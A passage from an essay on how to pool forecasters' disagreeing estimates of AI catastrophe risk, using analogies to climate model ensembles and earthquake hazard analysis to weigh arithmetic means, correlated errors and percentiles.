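The indistinguishable reading gives an argument for the arithmetic pool even if no estimate is exactly right. On this reading, the credence an ideal reasoner would reach is like one more draw from the population that produced the forecasters' estimates. If 11 people say 0.12% and 11 say 20%, the ideal credence is equally likely to be near either figure. Averaging over these possibilities gives about 10.1%, and surveying more people of the same kind would not move this figure towards 1.7%.

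This argument gives every person an equal vote, so it depends heavily on who takes part. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its 22 participants because they disagreed, which gives us no reason to think that an ideal credence would fall near each group's figure half the time. The set of climate models had a milder version of this problem, because it included whichever models research centres had the interest and money to contribute. Most centres submitted only their best model, so the set could have missed extreme possibilities.

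Forecasters could take a test like Annan and Hargreaves', using questions with numerical answers, such as an AI system's score on a benchmark by a certain date. If the outcomes usually fell outside the forecasters' range, the spread of their estimates would be too narrow. The questions would have to cover many subjects, because one surprise about the speed of AI progress could push many outcomes the same way. As with the tests on the present climate, even a good result might be little evidence about how well the range covers the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

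The errors of climate models built by 16 institutions in 11 countries had a measured correlation of about 0.25. Nobody has measured the correlation between forecasters' errors about AI risk. If it were also about 0.25, 22 people would be equivalent to about 3.5 independent forecasters. On the same assumptions as before, the noise model would then give a 6.6% credence in a catastrophe, instead of 2.3% with independent errors.

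The earthquake debate's point about the best available model applies directly to AI risk. A listener may be unwilling to call either camp's world model true, but still think the concerned camp's has an even chance of being the better one. To justify an average of 10.1%, the listener must also believe that the risk would be about 20% if the concerned model were the better one, and about 0.12% if the sceptical one were.

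The main objection to the mean hazard applies less well to AI risk. Strong shaking can recur at a site, so it has a long-run frequency that the mean might miss. A listener who wants a credence in an existential catastrophe has no such frequency to estimate, because the event can happen only once. Percentiles also work badly when the estimates fall into two equal camps. The 15th percentile of the running example is 0.12% and the 85th is 20%, but any figure in between could serve as the median.

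Some earthquake engineers prefer a high percentile, such as the 85th or 90th, and may have good reason to build in a margin of safety. But someone who called the 85th percentile of AI risk estimates "the risk" would be mixing a credence with a decision about how cautious to be.

Zanetti and colleagues warn that combining many experts' judgements can produce a result that nobody is responsible for, which they call the "no one's model" problem. An average of 10.1% has the same weakness, since neither camp has to defend it.
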